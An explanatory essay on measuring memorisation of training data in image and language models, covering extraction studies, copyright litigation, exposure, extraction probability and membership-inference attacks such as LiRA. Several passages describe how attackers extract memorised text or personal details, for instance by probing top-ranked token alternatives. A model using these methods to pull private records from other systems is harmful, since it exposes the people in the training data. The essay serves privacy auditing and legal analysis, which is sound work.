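A study of image models led to a dispute about arithmetic. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a model trained on 160 million captioned images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a written prompt. This randomness normally makes each picture different, so when many attempts from the same prompt produce almost the same picture, the model has probably memorised it.

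The researchers selected the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates, since these were the most likely to be memorised. They used each caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, or 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they flagged the result as possibly memorised. They then compared the strongest candidates with the training images. A numerical similarity test confirmed 94 memorised images, and checking by eye raised the total to 109.

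One legal filing stressed that only 109 of the 175 million generated images were duplicates or near-duplicates. Carlini, who co-wrote the study, calls 175 million "just wrong" as the denominator and says it should be 350,000, which makes the rate 500 times higher.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 109 ÷ 175 million | 0.00006% | Nothing useful, because it divides training images by generated pictures |
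| At least 1,090 ÷ 175 million | At least 0.0006% | The share of generated pictures that were near-copies |
| 109 ÷ 350,000 | 0.03% | The share of the tested training images that the attack extracted |
| 109 ÷ 160 million | 0.00007% | A lower bound on the share of all training images that the model memorised |

The filing's calculation would be wrong even as a rate per generated picture. The 109 are distinct training images, and the researchers flagged an image only if at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated for it were nearly the same. So there were at least 1,090 near-copies.

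Carlini's denominator is better, but 0.03% probably overstates the rate of memorisation for the whole training set, because the researchers deliberately chose the most duplicated images. But their filter also missed images that the model reproduced only occasionally. If a caption led to a near-copy in 1% of attempts, 500 attempts would produce 5 on average, and the chance of reaching the required 10 would be only about 3%. Yet a user who tried that caption 500 times would almost certainly get a copy. Carlini adds that researchers looking for copyright problems might have used another method and found a much higher rate.

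The study is more relevant to copyright than its privacy aims suggest. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the extracted images, and 35% of the images carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Most of the rest had no notice but might still be protected by copyright. A single photograph can raise a privacy question for the person in it and a copyright question for the photographer.

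### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The 109 images also came up in a lawsuit by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, companies that built or used Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt argued that if researchers had found only 109 near-copies among the 350,000 most duplicated images, it was implausible that the model could reproduce the artists' works. This was a fair argument about probability, since the model would be less likely to reproduce a picture that appeared online only once or twice than a heavily duplicated one.

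Judge William Orrick declined to dismiss the claims on this basis. Carlini quotes with approval the judge's statement that the study was only one part of the artists' allegations, and that they disputed what its sample size and results implied. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the companies' interpretation of the study could not end the case.

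In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), from the same federal district court as the Copilot ruling, Judge Orrick also allowed a claim that Stability had induced others to infringe. The artists relied partly on a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited academic work showing that training images can sometimes be reproduced. Orrick deferred the question of whether such reproductions were a glitch, as Stability claimed, or happened by design, as the artists claimed.

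The Copilot and *Andersen* rulings were early, pre-trial decisions that involved research by Carlini and others. The outcomes differed mainly because the plaintiffs had to show different things. The developers needed a plausible claim that Copilot would output identical copies of their code in normal operation, and a study of what other models can do under attack was weak support for that. The artists needed a plausible claim that Stable Diffusion could reproduce protected parts of their works. Evidence that it sometimes reproduces training images gave that claim some support, although it did not prove that the model had memorised any particular artist's picture.

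A later stage of the case will require better evidence. On 28 September 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The law on inducement may also have changed. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet service providers' liability for their users' infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Midjourney relies on that decision in a separate case brought by film studios, and the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

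### Why a low rate does not prove privacy

Conversely, a low rate under ordinary prompts does not prove that a model keeps personal data private. GitHub's study of Copilot found one recitation per user every ten weeks, and no recitations of code that appeared in fewer than ten files. But *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* cites a finding that Copilot output real people's names and physical addresses.

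GitHub's method could not have ruled this out. Its software ignored overlaps shorter than 60 words and punctuation marks, and a name and address usually take fewer than 20. The threshold was sensible for a study designed to find copied code, because a shorter one would have flooded the engineer with trivial matches. But it made the results almost useless as evidence about addresses.

Ordinary prompts would be a problem even with a perfect matching rule. For a given person, the rate of disclosure across all conversations is roughly

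$$\text{rate} = q \times p,$$

where $q$ is the share of conversations in which someone asks for that person's details, and $p$ is the chance that the model reveals them when asked. Suppose one conversation in 100 million includes a request for a particular woman's address, and the model answers correctly half the time. The overall rate is one disclosure in 200 million conversations. A tester who sampled a million conversations would have about a 99% chance of not seeing a single request for her address, let alone an answer. The sample would show no leaks, although anyone who asked would have a 50% chance of getting the address.

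To measure $p$, the tester has to ask for the address directly, many times. The average over all conversations is low mainly because $q$ is low, and $q$ can rise suddenly if someone starts looking for her.

The people at greatest risk may also be unusual. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract 500 training images from Imagen, a larger image model from Google, choosing the images that differed most from the rest. They recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion. Three out of 500 is a small share, but a model trained on hospital scans could expose a patient whose rare condition made the scan stand out, and a random sample of patients would probably miss that person.

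Carlini reports that researchers attacking ChatGPT, a deployed chatbot, extracted memorised training data at a much higher rate than from earlier models, even though its developer had trained it further to behave well. Most of this text was boilerplate from the web, which hardly matters for copyright. The result is still worrying for privacy, because a model trained on medical records would presumably output those too.

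Longer prompts reveal more memorised text. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model outputs a passage only after an exact prompt of 100 tokens, ordinary users are unlikely to see it and most attackers won't find it, but an auditor can miss it for the same reason. They conclude that a proper privacy audit of a large model probably has to use prompts taken from the training data, because nobody knows another way to find the most hidden memorised passages.

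An audit that prompts a model with part of a document can overstate the danger from a stranger, who doesn't have that text. It may be realistic for a former colleague with an old email thread, or a relative with the first page of a medical letter. A privacy test should include prompts based on what each of these people would know, and report the results separately. A patient is much safer if the model reveals their diagnosis only to someone who can already quote most of the letter than if a name is enough.

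## Deciding what counts as a match

A tester who searches a model's outputs for training text has to decide how much text must match and how closely. Researchers usually require a long match because it is strong evidence of memorisation. But this rule misses leaked phone numbers and plots retold in new words. Accepting shorter or looser matches can catch both, but it also catches a lot of text that a model could produce without having memorised anything.

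The right rule depends on what the tester is looking for.

| What the tester is looking for | What should count as a match | Common causes of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording in news and other factual writing | A long passage, allowing a few small changes | Stock phrases and shared quotations |
| Copied characters and plot in fiction | The same distinctive characters and events, in any words | Stock plots, or a prompt that supplied the story |
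| A phone number or address | The exact detail, linked to the right person | Lucky guesses |
| A diagnosis | The same condition in any words, linked to the right person | Conditions that many people have |

### Fifty tokens and the negative control

The usual minimum match length is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words according to Cooper. The exact number is arbitrary, but researchers chose a cautious length because they consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed one.

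A tester can check whether a threshold is long enough by running a **negative control**, which is the same test on text the model cannot have trained on. Cooper and colleagues included one in their test of OLMo 2 32B, which compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended.

| Length of the ending | Training passages completed | New passages completed |
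|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Many of the 10-token test's matches are guesses, although it seems to find ten times as much memorisation as the 50-token test. The researchers also ran a version based on extraction probabilities, and set each test to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of new passages. After subtracting those false matches, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the training passages with the 50-token test and in only 1.06% with the 10-token test.

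A control is also useful when the prompt, rather than the model's memory, might be producing the quotation. One earlier method counted a quotation as memorised if a computer search could find a prompt, shorter than the quotation, that made the model output it. The search found such a prompt for Llama 2 13B and Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues got the same result for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

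Good controls are hard to find because even a later book can quote text the model was trained on. To test Llama 3.1 70B on *The Hunger Games*, the researchers used a later novel by the same author, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as the control. That novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data, so they had to remove the quotations. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than anything left in the control. By this rule, memorised passages covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was tested against its own control. In another novel, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage counted as memorised.

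### Exposure: a measure for short secrets

A phone number takes up only a few tokens, and a search for strings that short will also find chance matches. If a model makes up a million seven-digit numbers and a tester compares them with a list of 1,000 real ones, about 100 will match by luck. Requiring the output to link the number to the right person removes most of these matches. The tester can also check whether the model gives the true number a higher probability than every other possible number.

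Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a measure of this preference, called **exposure**, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They planted a made-up secret, such as a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, in the training data. After training, they compared the probability that the model gave the sentence with the true number against its probability with other numbers. If $R$ is the set of possible secrets and the most probable one has rank 1, then

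$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank of the true secret}).$$

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2(10^9) \approx 29.9$.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | Get it on the first guess |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | Get it within a thousand guesses |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | Get it within a million guesses |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | Do no better than chance |

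Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The measure also has a kind of built-in negative control, because the planted number is random and so is equally likely to have any rank in a model that never saw it. The chance of an exposure of 10 or more by luck is therefore about one in a thousand, and of 20 or more about one in a million. A nine-digit number can thus be strong evidence of memorisation even though it is much shorter than 37 words.

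The 2019 models were tiny by current standards, but the calculation works for any model whose probabilities are available. Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails. Ranking a billion numbers one by one is slow, so the researchers also developed ways to estimate the rank.

The main limitation is that only someone who controls the training data can plant a secret in it. The result also applies directly only to the planted secret, not to any real person's number. By planting some numbers once and others ten or a hundred times, developers can also learn how much repetition it takes for their model to memorise a secret.

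Exposure is less useful for detecting a memorised diagnosis, because there are few possible answers. With a list of 1,000 conditions, the maximum exposure is about 10. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has HIV, the maximum is 1, and a coin toss would get the right answer half the time. Some conditions are also much more common than others, so a model that guesses "high blood pressure" for every older man will often be right.

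A tester can account for correct guesses by comparing groups. Suppose a model names the correct condition for 30% of the patients in its training data, but for only 12% of similar patients who were not in it. The 18-point difference is evidence of memorisation, although it doesn't prove that the model memorised any particular patient's diagnosis. A patient whose employer receives the correct diagnosis may suffer the same harm whether the model memorised it or guessed.

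### Thin and thick protection

In copyright, the more original expression a work contains, the less closely a copy has to match it to infringe. Lawyers call protection **thin** when a work consists mostly of facts, and **thick** when its author invented most of it.

*Feist v. Rural* (1991) is the classic US case on thin copyright protection. Rural Telephone had planted fictitious listings in its phone directory to catch anyone who copied it, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory. Although Feist had clearly copied the listings, the Supreme Court held that it had not infringed, because names and numbers in alphabetical order are facts without any original expression.

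Copyright protects a news article more than a phone listing because a journalist chooses how to word it. Anyone can use the events it reports, so a chatbot that describes them in its own words usually doesn't infringe. For factual writing, courts are therefore mainly concerned with near-verbatim copying, and searching for long matches is a reasonable way to find it.

In fiction, copyright can protect a detailed plot or a well-developed character as well as the wording, but not a general theme or a stock figure such as the absent-minded professor. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930) that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making "immaterial variations". In October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the New York authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs, holding that a jury could find a detailed summary of *A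 Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. A search for 50-token matches might miss that kind of similarity.

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this kind of copying. It gave models material from copyrighted fiction and checked their output for copied wording and for copied events and characters. The models it tested are now old, but its comparison of two sizes of Llama 3 is still instructive.

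| Type of copying | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Non-literal | 2.3% | 6.9% |

The smaller model copied events or characters more than ten times as often as it copied text, so a test for copied wording alone would have found almost no copying. The researchers also found that training a model to behave well could reduce literal copying while increasing non-literal copying.

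Non-literal copying can come from the prompt rather than from memory. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a detailed summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and asked for a passage in his style. The passage contained hardly any of Gaiman's sentences, but it included Coraline, her two elderly neighbours, their terriers Hamish, Andrew and Jock, and the man upstairs with his mouse circus. All of these were in the prompt, so the passage is no evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the book, though it might still be too close to the novel for copyright purposes.

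### The dispute over five-word matches

Liu and colleagues built on that experiment to make a much bigger claim, that leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books after some additional training. Prospective plaintiffs began asking Cooper about citing the paper in lawsuits. In September 2026 Cooper published a detailed critique arguing that the team's measurement method was invalid.

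The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style. The researchers then tested each model on books they had left out of this training:

1. They split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarised each excerpt at about half its length.
2. The fine-tuned model expanded each summary 100 times.
3. Software searched the outputs for any run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book, after removing five-word runs that were already in the prompt.
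4. The book's coverage was the share of its words that fell within at least one match.

Five words is a very short match. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", which a model could easily produce without having been trained on the book. Generating many outputs makes such coincidences far more likely to be counted. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book. If a phrase has a 1-in-100,000 chance of appearing in any one output, it has a 26% chance of appearing in at least one of the 30,000. If it does, the software marks every place in the book where the phrase occurs.

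The study covered 243 combinations of a book and a model. Cooper found that in 24 of them the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was supposed to expand.

The summaries could also reveal the original wording. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A good writer could produce the original eight words from that summary alone. The software would still count them as memorised, because no run of five words appears in both the prompt and the output. The released code also included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order.

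Cooper's last main objection was that the study had no proper negative control. The team could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, but instead they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories and described the resulting extraction as "near-zero". In that experiment, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4%, while its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that the team can't treat 19.4% as close to zero in a control and also as evidence that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

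### The authors' later evidence

The version of the paper dated 6 November 2026 doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but it includes analyses that bear on all three objections.

In a breakdown by length, most of the coverage comes from matches of five to nine words. This supports Cooper's suspicion that the headline figure depends on short matches.

The authors also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. They compared books with outputs that their models had written for unrelated books.

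| Comparison | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| A book and an unrelated book | 0.9% |
| A book and outputs written for an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| A book and outputs from a model fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2% |
| A book and outputs from a model fine-tuned on a different author | 48.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their results reflect genuine memorisation because they are well above the 11.1% floor. This is a useful check, and chance phrases alone clearly don't explain the results. However, the floor is already almost a third of the same-author average, and it is probably too low because the outputs in this comparison came from summaries of a different book, which didn't supply the right names and events. The control Cooper asked for would use a new book and summaries of that book.

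To find out whether the summaries gave the text away, the authors measured each summary's overlap with its excerpt. On average, a summary contained 57% of the excerpt's proper nouns and 20% of its other substantial vocabulary. None of the four overlap measures had a correlation above 0.09 with the length of the excerpt's longest verbatim match. This is good evidence that leaky summaries don't explain the long matches, but Cooper's concern was about short matches, which this analysis doesn't examine.

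The study's strongest evidence is the long verbatim runs that its fine-tuned models produced. Some exceed 460 words, and Cooper accepts that these are genuine extraction. For GPT-4o, about 40% of the runs longer than 20 words came from a part of the book that the prompt didn't summarise, so the model could not have pieced them together from the summary. The paper provides strong evidence that these models memorised substantial passages and that fine-tuning can bring them out, but it doesn't establish that they memorised 85–90% of any book.

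The coverage figure is even less informative about market harm, because the outputs are a poor substitute for the book. Liu and colleagues ask why anyone would pay for an article or book that an AI system can deliver, but their procedure produces scattered fragments mixed with new text, and it requires the original book to write the summaries and pick out the matches. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 for each of the 81 books, which is more than a copy would usually cost.

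Cooper allows that researchers could combine short matches into a valid measure if they used a suitable control to work out how many to expect by chance. Without that control, a tester should report the longest runs and the coverage from matches of at least 50 tokens.

### What exact matching misses

A rule can also be too strict, because one changed comma makes a passage fail an exact test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* therefore allows up to five tokens in a 50-token passage to be inserted, deleted or replaced, and tests OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data.

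| How the model chose its output | Exact match | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Random sampling, counting passages with at least a 0.1% chance | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test (top left) found less than a quarter as many matches as the most permissive one. At least some of the extra matches were real memorisation, because the rates for passages written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

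The difference was even greater for some passages of *The Great Gatsby*. With up to five changes allowed, 4,324 passages were extractable from Llama 2 70B, and 1,606 of them counted only because of that allowance. For 1,289 of these, the model had no chance of producing the exact text under the sampling settings used. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed only by a space after a dash. The space would not matter to a court, but an exact test would miss the passage, and so would a filter that blocks only exact matches.

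The same tolerance would be a mistake for a phone number. Changing five tokens could replace the whole number while leaving the rest of a 50-token passage intact, and the test would report a leak that hadn't happened. Testers should ignore differences in format, such as spaces and hyphens, but require the digits to match.

A nearly correct number can still be dangerous. If an attacker knows that exactly one digit of a nine-digit number is wrong, only 81 corrections are possible, compared with a billion possible numbers at the start. A strict test would count the model's answer as wrong, although the attacker now has almost all the information.

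Chen and Shokri studied such near misses in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026). They tested Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on the last ten tokens of passages from its training data. For each token, they supplied the correct preceding text and checked whether the model ranked the true token first. The model got all ten tokens right for 10.5% of the passages. It missed only one or two in another 18.7%, which the usual test would classify as safe.

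Comparing the model with a much smaller one from the same family can recover some of the missing tokens. If the large model gives a token a much higher probability than the small one does, it may have learned that token from the specific passage. This method recovered the complete ending for an average of 9.1% of the passages with one missing token, but only 0.2% of those with two. It also got about 13% of the easy endings wrong, so an attacker would want to use it alongside the ordinary method.

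These success rates are low, but they are for a single attempt. When the true token was not the model's first choice, it was among the top 20 in roughly 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of text. Chen and Shokri note that OpenAI's chat interface for developers can reveal the probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each step. An attacker who can check guesses, for example by calling a phone number, could try the likely alternatives.

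But the study's percentages probably overstate memorisation. It used ten-token endings and didn't report the same measurement for new text, and in the OLMo experiment many matches of that length were guesses. The model did best on computer code, which is often easy to predict, completing more than 40% of the endings. The passages also contained no sensitive personal information. A privacy tester could adapt the method to planted numbers, whose random digits would be much harder to guess, and count how many digits the model gets right instead of recording only a pass or fail.

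## Choosing a statistic: averages, works and individual records

Most studies of memorisation report an average, such as the share of all tested passages that a model reproduced. Averages are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how much of a particular novel a model can reproduce, or how likely it is to reveal a particular patient's diagnosis. A copyright claim usually needs a figure for the individual work, and a privacy assessment needs one for the most exposed person.

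### Two models with the same average

Suppose two developers each train a model on the records of a million people. In model A, every record has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking each time someone asks for it. In model B, one woman's record leaks every time, and nobody else's ever does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a leak per request | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
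| Chance for the most exposed person | 1 in a million | 100% |
| Chance that 1,000 requests reveal that person's record | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different records leaked after 1,000 requests for each | About 1,000 | 1 |

A regulator who saw only the average couldn't tell these models apart, even though model A might pass the EU test for anonymity and model B would certainly fail it.

The comparison changes if the records are songs. US courts award statutory damages per work, so after those requests the developer of model A could owe about 1,000 awards and the developer of model B only one. But the owner of the song in model B has much stronger evidence that people can use the model instead of buying the song.

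### The extraction probability of a passage

A more informative statistic starts with the **extraction probability** of a single passage, its chance of appearing in response to a given prompt. For a prompt $c$ and a passage of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, it is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The tester calculates $p$, the chance that one attempt produces the passage, by multiplying together the chances of each correct token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. On average, it takes $1/p$ attempts for the passage to appear. In the earlier example of 50 tokens with a 90% chance each, $p$ is about 0.5%, so the average is about 194 attempts. It takes about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage.

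| Chance of each correct token | Chance of a 50-token passage | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 83.2% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95.5% | 10% | 10 |
| 98.6% | 50% | 2 |

Small differences in the probability of each token multiply into very large differences in the probability of a whole passage. Passage length matters just as much. If a model gives each token a 90% probability, it would take about 38,000 attempts on average to produce a 100-token passage. Probabilities from two studies are therefore comparable only if the passages are the same length.

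*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the probability of extraction because the usual yes-or-no test ignores variation in sampled outputs.

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate $p$ exactly without generating any text. Running the whole passage through the model once gives the probability of every token, and multiplying these gives $p$. This method can measure probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* mentions passages that would take more than 10 million billion attempts to reproduce.

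Outsiders can rarely do this for the best-known chatbots. Understanding AI reported in June 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had increasingly restricted access to token probabilities. Without these probabilities, a tester has to sample outputs and needs about 100,000 attempts to estimate an extraction probability of 0.1% reliably.

Like other exact tests, the formula does not count near-verbatim copies. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of getting one of the three was about 36%.

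Adding up the probabilities of every near-verbatim version is impossible, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens replaced. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a method that keeps only the most probable partial outputs at each step, usually 20 of them. It then adds up the probabilities of the final outputs that are close enough to the original. The true risk is at least this total, and the calculation takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

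### Seventeen models and fifty books

Cooper and colleagues used extraction probabilities to compare average memorisation with memorisation of particular books. They tested 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on text from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

To calculate average rates, the researchers took ten 100-token passages from each of 12,000 books and gave 13 of the models the first half of each passage. Under the yes-or-no test, the models completed between 0.09% and 0.25% of the passages, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate. Its rate rose to about 0.75% when the researchers counted every passage with an extraction probability of at least 0.01%. By either measure, these models had memorised little of a typical book.

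The researchers then examined 50 books much more closely, using ten of the models. They tested a passage starting every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. This let them estimate how much of each book a model could reproduce at a given probability. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

| Model and book | At least 75% | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
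|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

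At a probability of at least 50%, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 43% of *Harry Potter* but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*. An average over Books3 would not show this difference, because a model that memorised one book completely and nothing else in the collection would have an average rate of about 0.0005%.

Memorisation also varies widely between models, even those trained on the same work, so a figure for one model is a poor guide to another. Llama 1 65B is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and comes from the same company, but it could reproduce only about a tenth as much of *Harry Potter* at the 50% level. Pythia 12B was also trained on the book but memorised almost none of it.

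Each test behind the 43% figure gave the model the 50 tokens just before the passage, so the figure doesn't mean that a user could get 43% of the book just by asking for it. If every passage had a 50% chance, the model would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. For this book, though, that calculation underestimates how well the model can reproduce long stretches of text. Doubling the prompt to 100 tokens often raised the probability well above 90%, which helps to explain how the model could regenerate nearly the whole book from its opening.

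The choice of threshold also makes a large difference. An expert for the author could truthfully say that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of *Harry Potter*, and an expert for Meta could say 17%. A court should ask for the results at several thresholds, along with the length of the passages and the prompts.

### Consequences for the "rare bug" defence and class actions

AI companies have often described memorisation as a rare bug. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI called the reproduction of articles "fringe behavior" in its response to the *New York Times*. The averages in the books study support that description for most text. But they are a poor answer to the copyright owners of *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, both of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost entirely.

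A low average can also lead to high damages when the collection is large. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if a model contained infringing copies of 3% of the books in Books3, the maximum statutory damages would be nearly $1 billion. They chose 3% for illustration and did not measure it.

For most authors, however, a figure for their own book would help the defence. The models had memorised little of most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' tested books. One exception was Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, parts of which Llama 2 70B had memorised. The experts in that case, who recovered at most 50 words, may have had less success than the books study because they used different prompts and models. The books study used base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave like chatbots.

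Even a very low percentage doesn't settle a claim. In a 100,000-word novel, 0.12% is about 120 words, and somebody has to read them to see whether they are a famous opening or an ordinary description of a car park.

Differences between books also create a problem for class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many. A US court will certify a class only if its members' claims have enough in common. Cooper and colleagues argue that this will be hard to show when one author's book is almost completely memorised and another's hardly at all, and that plaintiffs might have to test every book. They found large differences even between books by the same author. Without a class action, most authors probably couldn't afford to sue.

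Testing every book looks practical. The researchers ran 40,000 passages in at most 45 minutes on a machine with four AI chips. At that speed, testing 100 passages from each of 200,000 books would take about 16 days. This would miss short memorised extracts but would separate heavily memorised books from the rest. The researchers also found that a sampling method that needs less computation gave reasonable estimates for individual books. Plaintiffs could use such a test to propose a narrower class, limited to books above a set level of memorisation.

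The difficulty also depends on the claim. If authors sue over the copying of their books to build a training set, their claims concern much the same act for every book. Memorisation matters more if they claim that the model contains or outputs their work.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Privacy researchers often study individual records through **membership inference**, working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, so the model doesn't need to output it. Knowing that the record was in the training data can still reveal something sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learned that a man's record was in the training data would know he had HIV.

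Models usually predict their training data better than new data. In a simple attack, the attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if the model predicts it well enough. Researchers used to judge such attacks by their average accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of training records and new ones.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed how misleading an attack's overall accuracy can be. The simple attack was right 60% of the time on an image classifier, a model that sorts photographs into categories. But among the 1% of photographs it ranked as most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy came from recognising photographs that were not in the training data.

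An average can also hide the complete exposure of a few people. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.05%, barely better than chance. Another attack could have the same accuracy by being right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but it would be useless to an attacker.

Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed scoring an attack by the share of training records it finds under a strict limit on false positives, such as wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the records that were not in the training data. The simple attack found no training records within that limit.

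Their own attack, LiRA, found about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks did. The attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without it, then compares how well each group predicts the record and checks which group the target model resembles more. This comparison accounts for records that are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

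### Defences that protect most people

The new measure was a big improvement, but it still averages over people. It gives the share of training records an attacker can find, not the risk to any one record, so a developer could improve the score just by adding records that are easy to protect.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes this point with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which announces whether one chosen person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on a million records, an attack on this defence would score at most one in a million better than guessing. The defence would therefore pass easily, even though the chosen person, like the woman in model B, would have no privacy.

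To test whether real models have the same problem, the researchers used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of a standard set of 50,000 photographs. This let them calculate the risk for each photograph separately. With false positives limited to 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of the training photographs, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed one. The photographs at greatest risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a picture of a boat on land.

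Few testers have the resources to train 20,000 models. The researchers got a similar result with 64 by planting 500 deliberately mislabelled photographs in the training data and attacking only those. Attacking the 500 most exposed real photographs worked less well, because the risk fell steeply after the first few, so the average success rate was only 63%.

They then tested five methods that might protect training data. Against every method, the attack succeeded at least twice as often on planted photographs as on ordinary ones, and against one it succeeded more than 50 times as often. The methods also ranked differently. One method trained a model on private photographs, used it to generate synthetic images, and trained a second model only on those. It was among the best of the five on average but second-worst for the most exposed photographs, which the attack identified 72% of the time.

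Another method, SELENA, trained several models on different parts of the data. A final model learned about each photograph only from models trained without it. This protected a photograph well if it was unlike any other. But if the training data contained a near-copy, models trained on the near-copy could pass the information to the final model. Adding duplicates raised the attack's success rate on mislabelled photographs from 14% to 53%. A person's details could leak in the same way if they appear in several documents, even if the developer protects each document.

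These experiments used small image classifiers and a single collection of photographs, so their percentages don't apply to chatbots. The lesson about averages still holds, because adding safe records can dilute an average for any model.

### Membership inference on language models

LiRA is difficult to use on language models because training even one large model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The largest had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

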